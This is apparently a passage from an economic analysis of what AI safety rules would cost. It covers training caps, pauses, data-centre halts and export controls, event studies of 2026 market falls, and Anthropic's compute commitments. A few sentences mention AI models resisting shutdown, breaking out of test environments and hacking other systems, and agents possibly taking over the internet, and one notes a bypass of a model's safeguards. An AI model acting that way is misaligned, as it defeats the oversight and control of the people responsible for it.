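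Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Crowell & Moring says the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks. Nobody can know how long creating that agency would take, so the owner of a training cluster would not know whether to keep it ready or convert it to other uses.

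The bill's definition of superintelligence could matter even more. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. When Jacobs announced her own bill, she said that companies' models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban might cover models already on the market, and developers would lose current sales as well as future ones. If a model had to meet every criterion, the ban would probably not cover today's products.

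In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, drafted an international treaty that would cap training and gather AI chips where inspectors could supervise them. The draft has no legal force. If adopted, it would strand data center buildings that a cap alone might spare, because owners would have to move their chips to supervised sites. The chips could still run permitted models there. In Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus, $5.6 billion of computing equipment could move, but most of the $2.6 billion spent on the building and extra power infrastructure would have to stay.

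### Why a cap on training computation may bind less than it seems

Lawmakers like computation thresholds because developers can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it begins. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, for example, would require government evaluation of models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) puts the fine for deploying a model without taking part in the evaluation at $1 million a day. The bill uses the threshold to decide which models need evaluation, but a stricter rule could ban training above it.

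The usual estimate for training is six operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. A model that uses a trillion weights could therefore train on about 17 trillion tokens before reaching 10^26 operations:

6 × 10^12 weights × 1.7 × 10^13 tokens ≈ 10^26 operations

But developers can improve a model without a larger initial run by training it further on tasks where a program checks the answers. Suppose the initial run used 9 × 10^25 operations and later training used another 3 × 10^25. The total exceeds the threshold, but neither run does alone. Whether this model is legal depends on whether the rule adds the runs together. A rule would also have to specify whether to count the operations used to generate the practice answers that the model writes for its own training.

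A developer can also use more computation to answer each customer's question, by letting the model reason for longer or try several times and keep the best answer. If the model solves a certain kind of problem in 20 percent of attempts, ten independent attempts raise its chance of success to 89 percent (1 − 0.8^10), provided that a checker always recognises a correct solution. None of this computation counts towards a limit on training. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the trillion-weight model would use another 10^26 operations to produce 50 million answers of a million tokens each.

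A cap on initial training would strand only some of today's training chips, because developers would move many of them to later training and inference. Shareholders would still be worse off. A company pays for a better initial training run once and spreads the cost over every customer, but if it improves answers by having the model try each question ten times, it pays for ten attempts every time someone asks. Extra attempts also help less with work that no program can check, such as advice on business strategy. If lawmakers also counted all later training or limited inference, the chips would have fewer lawful uses and the loss would grow.

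### Halts on data-centre construction

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium on data-centre construction that would reportedly stop work already under way. Voters have passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring, though many such limits have little to do with AI safety. Halting construction eliminates the rent or computing income that the finished site would have earned, but models and completed data centres can keep operating.

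Halting a half-built site is costly because the owner has already spent money on it but can't earn anything from it until it is complete. Suppose work on the $8.2 billion campus stops for a year when the building is nearly done and the chips are already bought. The rent on the $2.6 billion of building and power equipment then comes a year late, which costs about $0.24 billion at a 10 percent discount rate. Meanwhile, the chips keep going out of date in storage. If they would have earned just enough over five years to repay their $5.6 billion price, missing the first year costs about $1.3 billion.

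A permanent halt to data centre construction may reduce the value of an unfinished building more than the value of the chips bought for it. The owner can sell the chips to someone with room for them, but an unfinished building in a remote place may be worth little more than its land and grid connection. Even the chips might sell badly if construction stopped everywhere, because existing data centres have limited space and power. A moratorium only on projects not yet started would avoid most of these losses.

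### Export and access controls

Export controls limit who may buy chips, and access controls limit who may use a chip or model remotely. The Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced on 30 April, would require export licences for certain chips, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that a later version, which lawmakers hoped to attach to the annual defence bill, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

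When a rule bars a customer, the seller's lost income is the difference between what that customer would have paid and what the next one will pay. By May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200 chip to China. At a hypothetical price of $30,000 per chip in China, a seller with no other customers would lose about $26 billion in sales. If customers elsewhere would pay $27,000, the loss would be about $2.6 billion. Sales that Nvidia had already stopped making would not count as losses from a ban.

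Share prices alone can't show how much export policy has cost investors. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal in November. The rental rule came out and lawmakers circulated new chip restrictions that same month, so any estimate of the policy's effect would have to separate it from the scandal's.

The owner of an overseas data centre built for Chinese tenants could lose more than a chip seller, because the data centre cannot move to another market. The owner might find other tenants at a lower rent, as long as the rule lets it keep the chips. If foreigners may not use a model, its developer loses their payments but can still use the same chips to serve customers at home.

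### Four conditions that decide the size of the loss

How far a company's value falls when a restriction passes depends on how strongly investors expected it. Suppose a rule would reduce a company's value by $10 billion and investors already see a 30 percent chance that it will pass. The company's market value is then already $3 billion lower, and passage reduces it by the other $7 billion. An analyst who looks only at the day of the vote will miss the first $3 billion.

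Strict rules would probably surprise investors while Donald Trump is president. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* identifies Trump's veto as the obstacle to a strong standalone bill. Congress could override it only with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the new Congress, so an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks tighter chip controls on China probably have majorities in both parties, so they should surprise investors less. A serious accident could change these odds quickly.

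A rule can also pass long before it takes effect. In the previous section, a glut that cut earnings by 40 percent cost the owner of year-old chips $4.1 billion. If the rule passed on the same day but the glut began 18 months later, the loss would be $2.4 billion, because the chips would earn their full income until then.

The length of a pause affects chips and companies differently. Chips earn nothing while idle, so losses grow with the length of the pause until the chips reach the end of their useful life. A long pause can permanently harm a developer if customers settle with a competitor or researchers leave. A company with large compute commitments might also run out of cash before the pause ends, even if its business would still be valuable afterwards.

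Restrictions that cover more countries can help developers but hurt chip owners. If every country restricts training, a developer's customers can't switch to better foreign models, but chip owners can't rent out training chips anywhere at the old price. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI argues that restraining only American developers is not enough, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Lifland and colleagues think pacing American development would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. If they are right, American developers would lose less ground to Chinese competitors.

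American states could also add to the cost of a federal rule. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three leading bills would override stricter state laws. A developer that satisfied the federal regulator might still have to meet a tougher standard in a large state or stop selling there. Anthropic's draft would override certain state laws, including California's.

A rule takes away current income as well as future income unless it exempts existing models and chips, which is called grandfathering. If a licensing law exempts models already on sale, their owners may even gain, because the law delays new competitors. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would not exempt a model that proved dangerous after release. An exemption for chips needs to cover their use as well as their ownership, because the right to keep a training cluster is worth little if the owner may no longer train on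 it.

The table gives rough judgements for rules that come with little notice, last two years, bind only American companies and leave existing models on sale. The construction halt covers unfinished sites.

| Restriction | Chips | Buildings and power | Compute commitments | Weights, research and teams | Shares in developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Small loss; other work continues | Small loss | Small loss; payments continue during reviews | Large loss if the regulator refuses a model | Moderate loss; larger if rivals face no delay |
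| Pacing rule | Small or moderate loss, depending on demand for inference | Moderate loss at remote training sites | Large loss if signed for faster growth | Current weights last longer; new research waits | Large loss from slower growth |
| Training cap or ban | Moderate loss; large if inference prices collapse | Large loss at remote training sites | Large loss | Current weights may gain; teams may break up | Large loss |
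| Construction halt | Large loss if they have no site; gain in finished data centres | Large loss at unfinished sites; gain at finished ones | Gain for capacity already running; delay for the rest | Small loss | Moderate loss if computing becomes scarce |
| Export or access control | Small loss if other buyers are waiting | Moderate loss at overseas sites built for barred customers | Small or moderate loss if foreign sales paid for them | Loss of foreign income from models | Moderate loss if foreign sales are large |

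## What was lost when restrictions came or were threatened

The losses estimated so far are for hypothetical campuses and developers. Real cases are scarce because governments had restricted very little frontier AI by the end of 2026. Nvidia wrote down chips that it could no longer export, and Anthropic withdrew two models for nearly three weeks. The rest of the evidence is mostly drops in share prices after alarming news, and it takes care to work out how much of each drop was due to the prospect of a safety rule.

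### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's value. They compare what the share price did when the news came out with what it would probably have done anyway. Most shares rise and fall with the whole market, some more than others, so a researcher starts by working out a share's usual relationship with the market:

usual return = α + β × market return

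A return is a percentage change in price. Beta (β) measures how strongly the share follows the market, and alpha (α) is its average daily drift, which is usually close to zero. The abnormal return is what remains:

abnormal return = actual return − usual return

A share with a beta of 1.5 and no drift would usually fall by 1.5 percent when the market falls by 1 percent. If it falls by 6 percent instead, the abnormal return is −4.5 percent, or $45 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days, so it includes the effect of investors who react late.

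*The Price of Permission* (2026) studies companies that newly qualified under two index providers' screening rules. It estimates alpha and beta from prices between 250 and 30 trading days before the event, leaving out the last 30 days so that early rumours don't distort the estimate. It then compares these companies with similar ones that still did not qualify. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) suggests using event studies to measure how fines affect the value of banks, which is closer to the case of a costly AI rule.

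The method works best when the news concerns one company and nothing else happens that day. News about AI policy usually concerns the whole industry at once, and AI shares swing widely even on days without such news. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, fell 7.9 percent on 23 June 2026. Business Today's *Wall Street Slides As AI Spending Fears Hammer Chip Stocks* (2026) attributed the fall to worries about debt-funded AI spending and interest rates. The index fell 6.3 percent on 1 July, according to Axios (2026). A fall of 6 percent on a day with safety news is therefore weak evidence that the news caused it, unless the pattern of which shares rose and fell also matches what the news would be expected to cause.

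Adjusting for the market index can also distort the estimate. AI companies make up so much of the index that news about AI moves the whole market, so the researcher subtracts part of the effect as if it were ordinary market movement.

### Nvidia's H20 chips

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers and had been selling it for over a year with the previous administration's approval. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to export the chip to China. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion that quarter for unsold chips and for supplies it had already agreed to buy, about a tenth of its $44.1 billion revenue (NVIDIA, 2025).

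The charge was so large because the H20 had almost no other use. Nvidia told investors that the chip had no market outside China and that the government had given it no grace period to sell its remaining stock, according to AllMind's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the roughly ten weeks before the rule, so a grace period of a few months might have prevented much of the charge.

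BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* reports that the company also could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the next. Adding the $4.5 billion charge to these $10.5 billion of missing sales would count some of the loss twice, because the sales would have paid for the chips in the warehouse. If, for example, Nvidia would have had to spend another $2 billion to make and deliver everything its Chinese customers wanted, the rule would have cost it $8.5 billion over the two quarters, made up of the $4.5 billion charge and $4 billion of profit it never earned.

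Little other than the rule could explain Nvidia's charge, since it covers particular chips and contracts and followed a rule with a known date. Nvidia still had to estimate how much of its inventory was worthless, and the final charge was smaller than it first expected. Chinese customers might also have bought less than Nvidia forecast, in which case the rule cost it less than $8.5 billion.

The loss was soon small relative to Nvidia's sales to other customers. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $81.6 billion for the same quarter a year later, up 85 percent. This growth did not recover the money spent on H20s, but it probably limited the later damage, because Nvidia could use its manufacturing capacity for chips it could still sell. The rule was meant to keep chips from China, so the case is better evidence about sudden rules and specialised products than about limits on American developers.

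### Anthropic's withdrawn models

Fortune (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general sale, while a small group of partners used Mythos 5 for cybersecurity. Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order relied on the Commerce Department's power over exports. According to UBS, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in hostile countries could use the models.

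American export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that these "deemed exports" can occur when a company's foreign employees or contractors use a controlled model, even indirectly through an internal tool. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. Although the order did not formally restrict American users, it therefore stopped all sales of the two models until the government lifted it. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts the interruption at 19 days.

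Anthropic discussed the episode in the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing and warned that similar orders could come again and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The article gives no figure for lost sales. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was a little over $11.5 billion, according to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, or about $126 million a day. Losing every sale for 19 days at that rate would have cost $2.4 billion, which is a rough upper limit. The true figure was probably a small fraction of that, because Anthropic's older models stayed on sale and customers had used Fable 5 for only three days.

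Later revenue doesn't help much in measuring the suspension's effect. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45 percent in three months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi considers that slow for the company, but blames unpopular models, a strong new competitor and concerns about how Fable 5 retained customers' data, which would have reduced sales even without the suspension. Weiss Ratings also argues that two revenue readings about two and a half months apart cannot isolate the suspension's effect.

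Anthropic had no listed shares in June, so nobody can run a proper event study. Traders could bet on its future share price through an online contract, which fell 3.7 percent after the order, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. The same percentage fall in Anthropic's $965 billion valuation from a recent funding round would be a loss of about $36 billion, at least fifteen times the ceiling on lost sales. Investors might have been pricing in future suspensions as well as this one. But only about $8.6 million was at stake in the contract, so a few traders could have moved the price. The price had also been near a record high after Fable 5's launch.

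FutureSearch forecast when Anthropic would list, both before and after the order. Its median date barely moved, from 20 to 15 December 2026, but the chance of a listing before 21 May 2027 fell from 88 to 78 percent, reflecting a small added chance of a long delay. UBS doubted that the government would keep the restrictions in place.

Investors may have been worrying more about Anthropic's dispute with the government than about AI rules in general. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Defense Department had called the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who expected the two sides to settle their dispute within 48 hours and start another six weeks later. His 48-hour prediction was wrong, but the risk of another dispute could lower Anthropic's value long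 after the models came back.

By November, Anthropic's expected valuation was well above June's $965 billion despite the suspension. According to a Bloomberg report reposted on Freedom Bunker, the company's likely value at listing had been cut to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion.

### The fall of 14 September

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. When markets opened on Monday, AI shares fell around the world. No government had adopted a rule, and President Trump rejected the warnings.

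The figures vary with the time of day. Those in the middle column come from The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* (2026), published while American markets were still open. The final figures come from the L.A. Times, The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026) and finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026).

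| Share or index | Fall during trading | Fall for the day |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 13.2% at its lowest | 11% |
| Philadelphia chip index | 6% | 5.9% |
| Nvidia | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| AMD | 5.6% | over 4% |
| Micron | 6.7% | over 5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | 1.7% | 0.8% |

Shares of companies that make machines for chip factories did worse than Nvidia's. Lam Research was down 8 percent during trading, and Applied Materials lost at least 7.1 percent by the close. Their sales depend on other companies building new factories, so they have more to lose if the industry grows more slowly.

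The S&P 500 lost only 0.48 percent. If the chip index usually moves 1.8 times as much as the market (an assumed beta), the market's decline would explain a fall of about 0.9 percent, leaving an abnormal return of about −5 percent. The chip index's fall was large, but it had fallen further on both 23 June and 1 July.

Interest rates are the main rival explanation. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5 percent for the first time since 2023, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that Wednesday. Higher rates lower the present value of distant profits, which hurts fast-growing companies most. Oil prices were also rising after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline.

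But higher rates should have hurt software companies too, and many of them rose. ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday gained between 4 and 7.4 percent, and more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. These software companies had fallen in earlier sessions because investors feared competition from AI. International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors* explains that some investors thought slower AI progress would protect these companies. UBS had predicted in June that traditional software would benefit if frontier progress slowed. Higher rates would not have produced this pattern, so fear of a slowdown probably caused much of the fall in chip shares.

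Investors may have been reacting partly to the danger Amodei described and not to the slowdown he proposed. He warned that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Shares in the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta rose by 12 to 14 percent, as might be expected if customers were about to spend more on protection.

SoftBank's fall is especially hard to interpret because Altman said that same weekend that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI, so a delayed listing would have hurt it even without a proposed slowdown. Nvidia's shares are better evidence of the proposal's effect.

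Investors also disagreed about whether to believe the warnings. Michael Burry called them "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth. Any investors who shared his view may have sold because they expected weaker demand. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no material slowdown, since companies could keep serving customers with current models. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, saw a substantial new risk for chip companies but did not expect the build-out to slow dramatically.

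The broader market recovered quickly. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, closed at a record on 6 October, a little over three weeks later. Investors may have decided that a slowdown was less likely, or good news on other subjects may have lifted the index while the worry remained, so the recovery doesn't show that they had been wrong to worry.

### Why a bill may leave prices unchanged

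The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced the same month, would restrict far more than Amodei proposed. But if the market stayed calm on the day they introduced it, that would be weak evidence that investors thought a ban would do no harm.

If a ban would cut a chip company's value by 40 percent, and introducing the bill raised the chance of a ban from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, the share price should fall by about 0.2 percent, far too little to notice among everyday movements. Trump could veto the bill, so investors had good reason to think it very unlikely to become law. Amodei's proposal didn't need a vote in Congress, because the companies themselves could slow down.

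September's fall in chip companies' share prices is not enough to estimate how much value a slowdown would destroy, because the fall depends on both the size of that loss and the change in its probability. An abnormal fall of 5 percent is consistent with a 12.5-point rise in the chance of a slowdown that would destroy 40 percent of the companies' value, or a 25-point rise in the chance of one that would destroy 20 percent. To estimate the loss, an analyst needs separate evidence about the probability, such as prediction-market prices.

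### Data centres that were never built

The consultant Lina Tayara writes in an Arab News opinion article (2026) that local opposition blocked or delayed almost $200 billion of American data-centre projects in the first half of 2026. In July the builder QTS gave up its Digital Gateway campus in Virginia, which would have been the world's largest, after years of opposition and lawsuits. In September another builder, Goodman, withdrew a project in Sydney that would have stood metres from homes.

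The $200 billion is the planned value of the projects, so the loss is much smaller. If the builders had spent 5 percent of that amount on land, design and permits, they could lose at most $10 billion of that spending, minus what they could get for selling the land. They would also lose the profit they expected, but some projects were only delayed, and builders may find other sites.

As with the local limits described earlier, very little of this concerns dangerous models. Wisconsin, for example, is requiring Oracle to post about $7 billion in collateral to protect household electricity customers. Oracle must pay to arrange the collateral and could lose the full sum if it fails to pay its share.

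### The November elections

Data centres were also an issue in the elections of 3 November. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned on pausing data-centre construction, won the race for governor of Texas. AI shares then had their worst day of the year.

The day before the vote, the Nasdaq 100 was already more than 10 percent below its October record because investors worried that AI spending was outpacing income, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq ends higher as AI heavyweights rebound ahead of midterm results* (2026).

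On Wednesday 4 November, after the election results were known, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both rose. But finanzen.at's *The AI Selloff Is Getting Worse* reports that shares in data-centre builders and power-equipment makers fell, some by 20 percent or more. Modine, which makes cooling equipment, lost 21 percent, while Nvidia lost about 3 percent. Large cloud companies avoided the sell-off because investors thought slower construction would limit their spending, according to CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans*.

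Almost everything fell on Thursday. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia chip index closed down more than 12 percent, Nvidia more than 9 percent and CoreWeave almost 10 percent. The data-centre companies IREN and Applied Digital lost more than 14 percent. Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2.2 percent each.

Estimates of that day's losses vary widely. KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) reports more than $2 trillion, Mint's *US Stocks* (2026) reports $2.5 trillion, and The Straits Times reports $3 trillion for the companies in the S&P 500. All three figures are declines in stock market value, and they include companies that have little to do with AI.

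The choice of days makes an even bigger difference. The table shows the change from the close on election day.

| Measured to the close on | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | +1.6% | +1.4% |
| 5 November | −2.8% | −4.2% |
| 6 November | −2.5% | −3.1% |

A researcher who used only the first day would conclude that the election helped technology shares, but including the second day would reverse that conclusion. The delay is also a reason to doubt that the election caused the whole fall. Investors knew the results on Wednesday morning, so if the new Congress alone had caused the fall, most of it should have come then. They may have needed a day to think about the states as well as Congress, and some may have sold on Thursday because prices were already dropping.

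Adjusting Nvidia's loss for the market's fall removes much of the effect being measured, because worries about AI were a large part of why the market fell. The S&P 500 dropped 4.4 percent on Thursday, so Nvidia, with a beta of 1.8, would usually have fallen by 7.8 percent. The adjustment therefore leaves an abnormal loss of only a little over 1 percent.

Interest rates probably played a smaller part than in September. On Thursday two Federal Reserve officials hinted at higher rates, but Mint reports that government bond yields fell that day as investors looked for safety. On Friday a strong jobs report made a rate rise more likely, yet technology shares went up. Company news is a better alternative explanation. Qualcomm fell 9.5 percent after disappointing phone-chip sales. Freedom Bunker mentions reports that week that the bank ING wanted to sell about $500 million of data-centre loans and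 that OpenAI was discussing changes to its capacity plans for 2027. Either report could have worried investors about demand.

The pattern of losses suggests that investors feared a construction halt more than limits on AI models. Shares in builders and their suppliers fell first, while the large cloud companies, which already own many finished data centres, lost least. CNA cites a UBS estimate that construction pauses could put around 30 percent of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk. CoreWeave is a partial exception, since a shortage of new data centres should raise rents on the chips it already has running. But its share price depends on rapid growth, and its heavy debts leave it little room for delay.

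KJZZ describes the vote as a revolt against data centres over their use of water and energy. Some investors, including David Busch of the investment firm Trajan Wealth, also expected more regulation of AI itself. There is no reliable way to divide the loss between fears about data centres and fears about AI regulation, and attributing all of it to safety policy would seriously overestimate that policy's cost.

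On Friday the chip index rose 4.2 percent, Nvidia 2.8 percent and AMD 11 percent, according to *Nasdaq rebounds but posts fourth straight weekly decline* (2026). The chip index had regained almost a third of Thursday's loss, and the Nasdaq about a fifth. Later prices don't reliably show how long the losses lasted, because Nvidia's shares fell again that month when its chief executive resigned.

### How large and how lasting

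Companies' demonstrable losses from restrictions are tiny compared with the falls in share prices. Fisher and Oliveira report in *Nasdaq plunges 5.5% as AI concerns erase post-midterm gains* that Nvidia lost roughly $450 billion in market value on 5 November, when no new rule took effect. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge is about 1 percent of that. The fall in market value is also much easier to reverse, because so much of a share price depends on the profits investors hope for, and investors can become more optimistic in an afternoon. Nvidia had to find a buyer for its H20s or write them off.

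A quick recovery in prices is therefore weak evidence of what an actual rule would cost. If prices recover because investors no longer expect a slowdown, prices would presumably fall again if a government imposed one, and stay down for as long as investors expected it to last. Anthropic's suspension comes closest to testing a real restriction on models, but it ended too soon to show whether customers would have left permanently.

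Research on share prices offers some help, though it concerns progress in AI and not rules against it. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares that move closely with AI shares earned higher returns than shares that don't, especially around releases of major models, but an important part of the difference built up gradually between releases. If fears of regulation also build up gradually, studies of single days will miss some of the loss. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined the reaction to news about AI agents in February 2026 and found that shares fell most sharply at companies whose revenue the agents threatened most directly. The study is exploratory, but it suggests that investors distinguish between business models, as they seem to have done with software companies in September and builders in November.

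A more convincing study would compare companies that a rule applied to with similar companies that it did not. A computation threshold might allow this if several developers were just above it and several just below. Few companies develop frontier models, and few of those have listed shares, so researchers may have to study their suppliers instead.

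## Who bears the loss

When a safety rule leaves a chip idle, whoever must keep paying for it loses money first. Often this is the developer, which has promised to rent the chip for years. If the developer runs out of money, the loss passes to the cloud company that owns the chip, then to the lenders who financed it. Some of it eventually reaches pension holders, electricity customers and taxpayers. Anthropic is the easiest developer to study because it had to publish the main terms of its contracts before it could sell shares to the public.

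### What Anthropic has promised to pay

An American company must file a registration statement before it lists its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October, left the total of its commitments blank. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amendment a week later put the total at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

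News reports had given much lower totals because they counted different things. The Wall Street Journal's figure, quoted by thezvi as around $450 billion, covers only cloud computing agreements. Reuters saw a confidential draft in September and reported at least $518 billion of planned spending with six partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). The New York Times counted up to $807 billion, which includes deals whose cost depends on how much capacity the suppliers deliver, according to the Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic's own total also includes contracts it signed after 30 September.

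The $895.4 billion figure excludes payments under arrangements with no fixed amount. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that these might add $150–175 billion, which would bring the total above $1 trillion. The table of obligations in the same filing shows only about $320 billion.

Any estimate of the loss depends on how much Anthropic must pay for capacity even if it no longer wants it. In the September draft, about 80 percent of the $518 billion, or roughly $414 billion, was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The share may be different for contracts added since.

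The table combines the latest amounts with the exit terms CNA reported from the draft. The SpaceXAI amount comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company formerly called xAI, rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic.

| Supplier | Commitment | How Anthropic could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion, to 2033 | It must pay for any shortfall in use |
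| Amazon | $110 billion, to April 2036 | It must pay for any shortfall, unless Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion, to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft fails to correct a serious breach |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Mostly only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Mostly by giving 90 days' notice |

The Amazon and SpaceXAI agreements are similar in size, but they put the loss on opposite sides. If a rule left Anthropic needing only $70 billion of Amazon's capacity over the decade, it would still owe Amazon the other $40 billion under what Mint's *Explained* calls a true-up provision. SpaceXAI's capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month once it is all available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. If the 90-day exit covers the whole agreement, Anthropic could leave after paying about $9.3 billion, and SpaceXAI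 would have to find another customer for the chips. The exit term comes from an earlier version of the deal, worth up to $84.5 billion, so it may have changed.

In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A developer that expected a strict rule might accept the extra cost because it could stop renting soon after the rule arrived.

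### How long Anthropic could keep paying

Anthropic's income is much less certain than its costs. Most of its customers pay for what they use, and its five largest brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that those customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic stays bound to its suppliers.

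In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. If a rule had cut that revenue by 20 percent without reducing costs, the operating loss would have been about $4 billion.

A ban on training could leave Anthropic with a lot of spare computing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. UBS estimated half for the whole industry. A ban might still allow some of the research. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it has, so it could sell them some of the spare capacity, though probably at a lower price.

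Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Its commitments include $69.8 billion due within the following twelve months and $447.5 billion due before the end of 2030.

Anthropic's listing went ahead on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts the total raised at $119.5 billion before expenses, at $83 a share and including a private sale to suppliers. About $2 billion of this went to existing shareholders. Together with the cash and investments Anthropic held in September, the rest comes to nearly $250 billion. That is more than half of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers by the end of 2030, before counting any revenue.

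Anthropic could probably keep paying through a pause of several months, and its shareholders would bear most of the loss. A permanent ban on training would be much harder to survive. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that almost all the remaining payments fall between 2031 and 2045, and the cash could run out well before then.

Anthropic could also raise money by selling more shares. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the listing price and about $2 trillion when trading opened at $111.50, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, but CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives a market value of $1.63 trillion. The earlier valuations seem to count employees' share options and restricted shares,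 which the later one leaves out. The company would have been worth about $2.2 trillion on 3 December if those were included.

A strict rule would force a developer to sell a larger share of itself to raise the same amount of money. At a value of $1.63 trillion, Anthropic could raise $50 billion by selling about 3 percent of the company. If its value fell by 57 percent, as in the earlier example of a developer whose expected growth slowed, it would have to sell about 7 percent.

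Veni Dhir of ADP Ventures said in Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) that infrastructure suppliers "capture the most certain returns". Those returns depend on the developers being able to pay. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so the rating agency sees a meaningful risk of default even without a new safety rule.

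### Clauses that move the loss

A developer might try to get out of its contracts by invoking a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an outside event, such as a war or a flood, prevents it from doing what it promised. These clauses often don't excuse a failure to pay, and a training ban wouldn't stop Anthropic from paying Amazon or running finished models on Amazon's chips.

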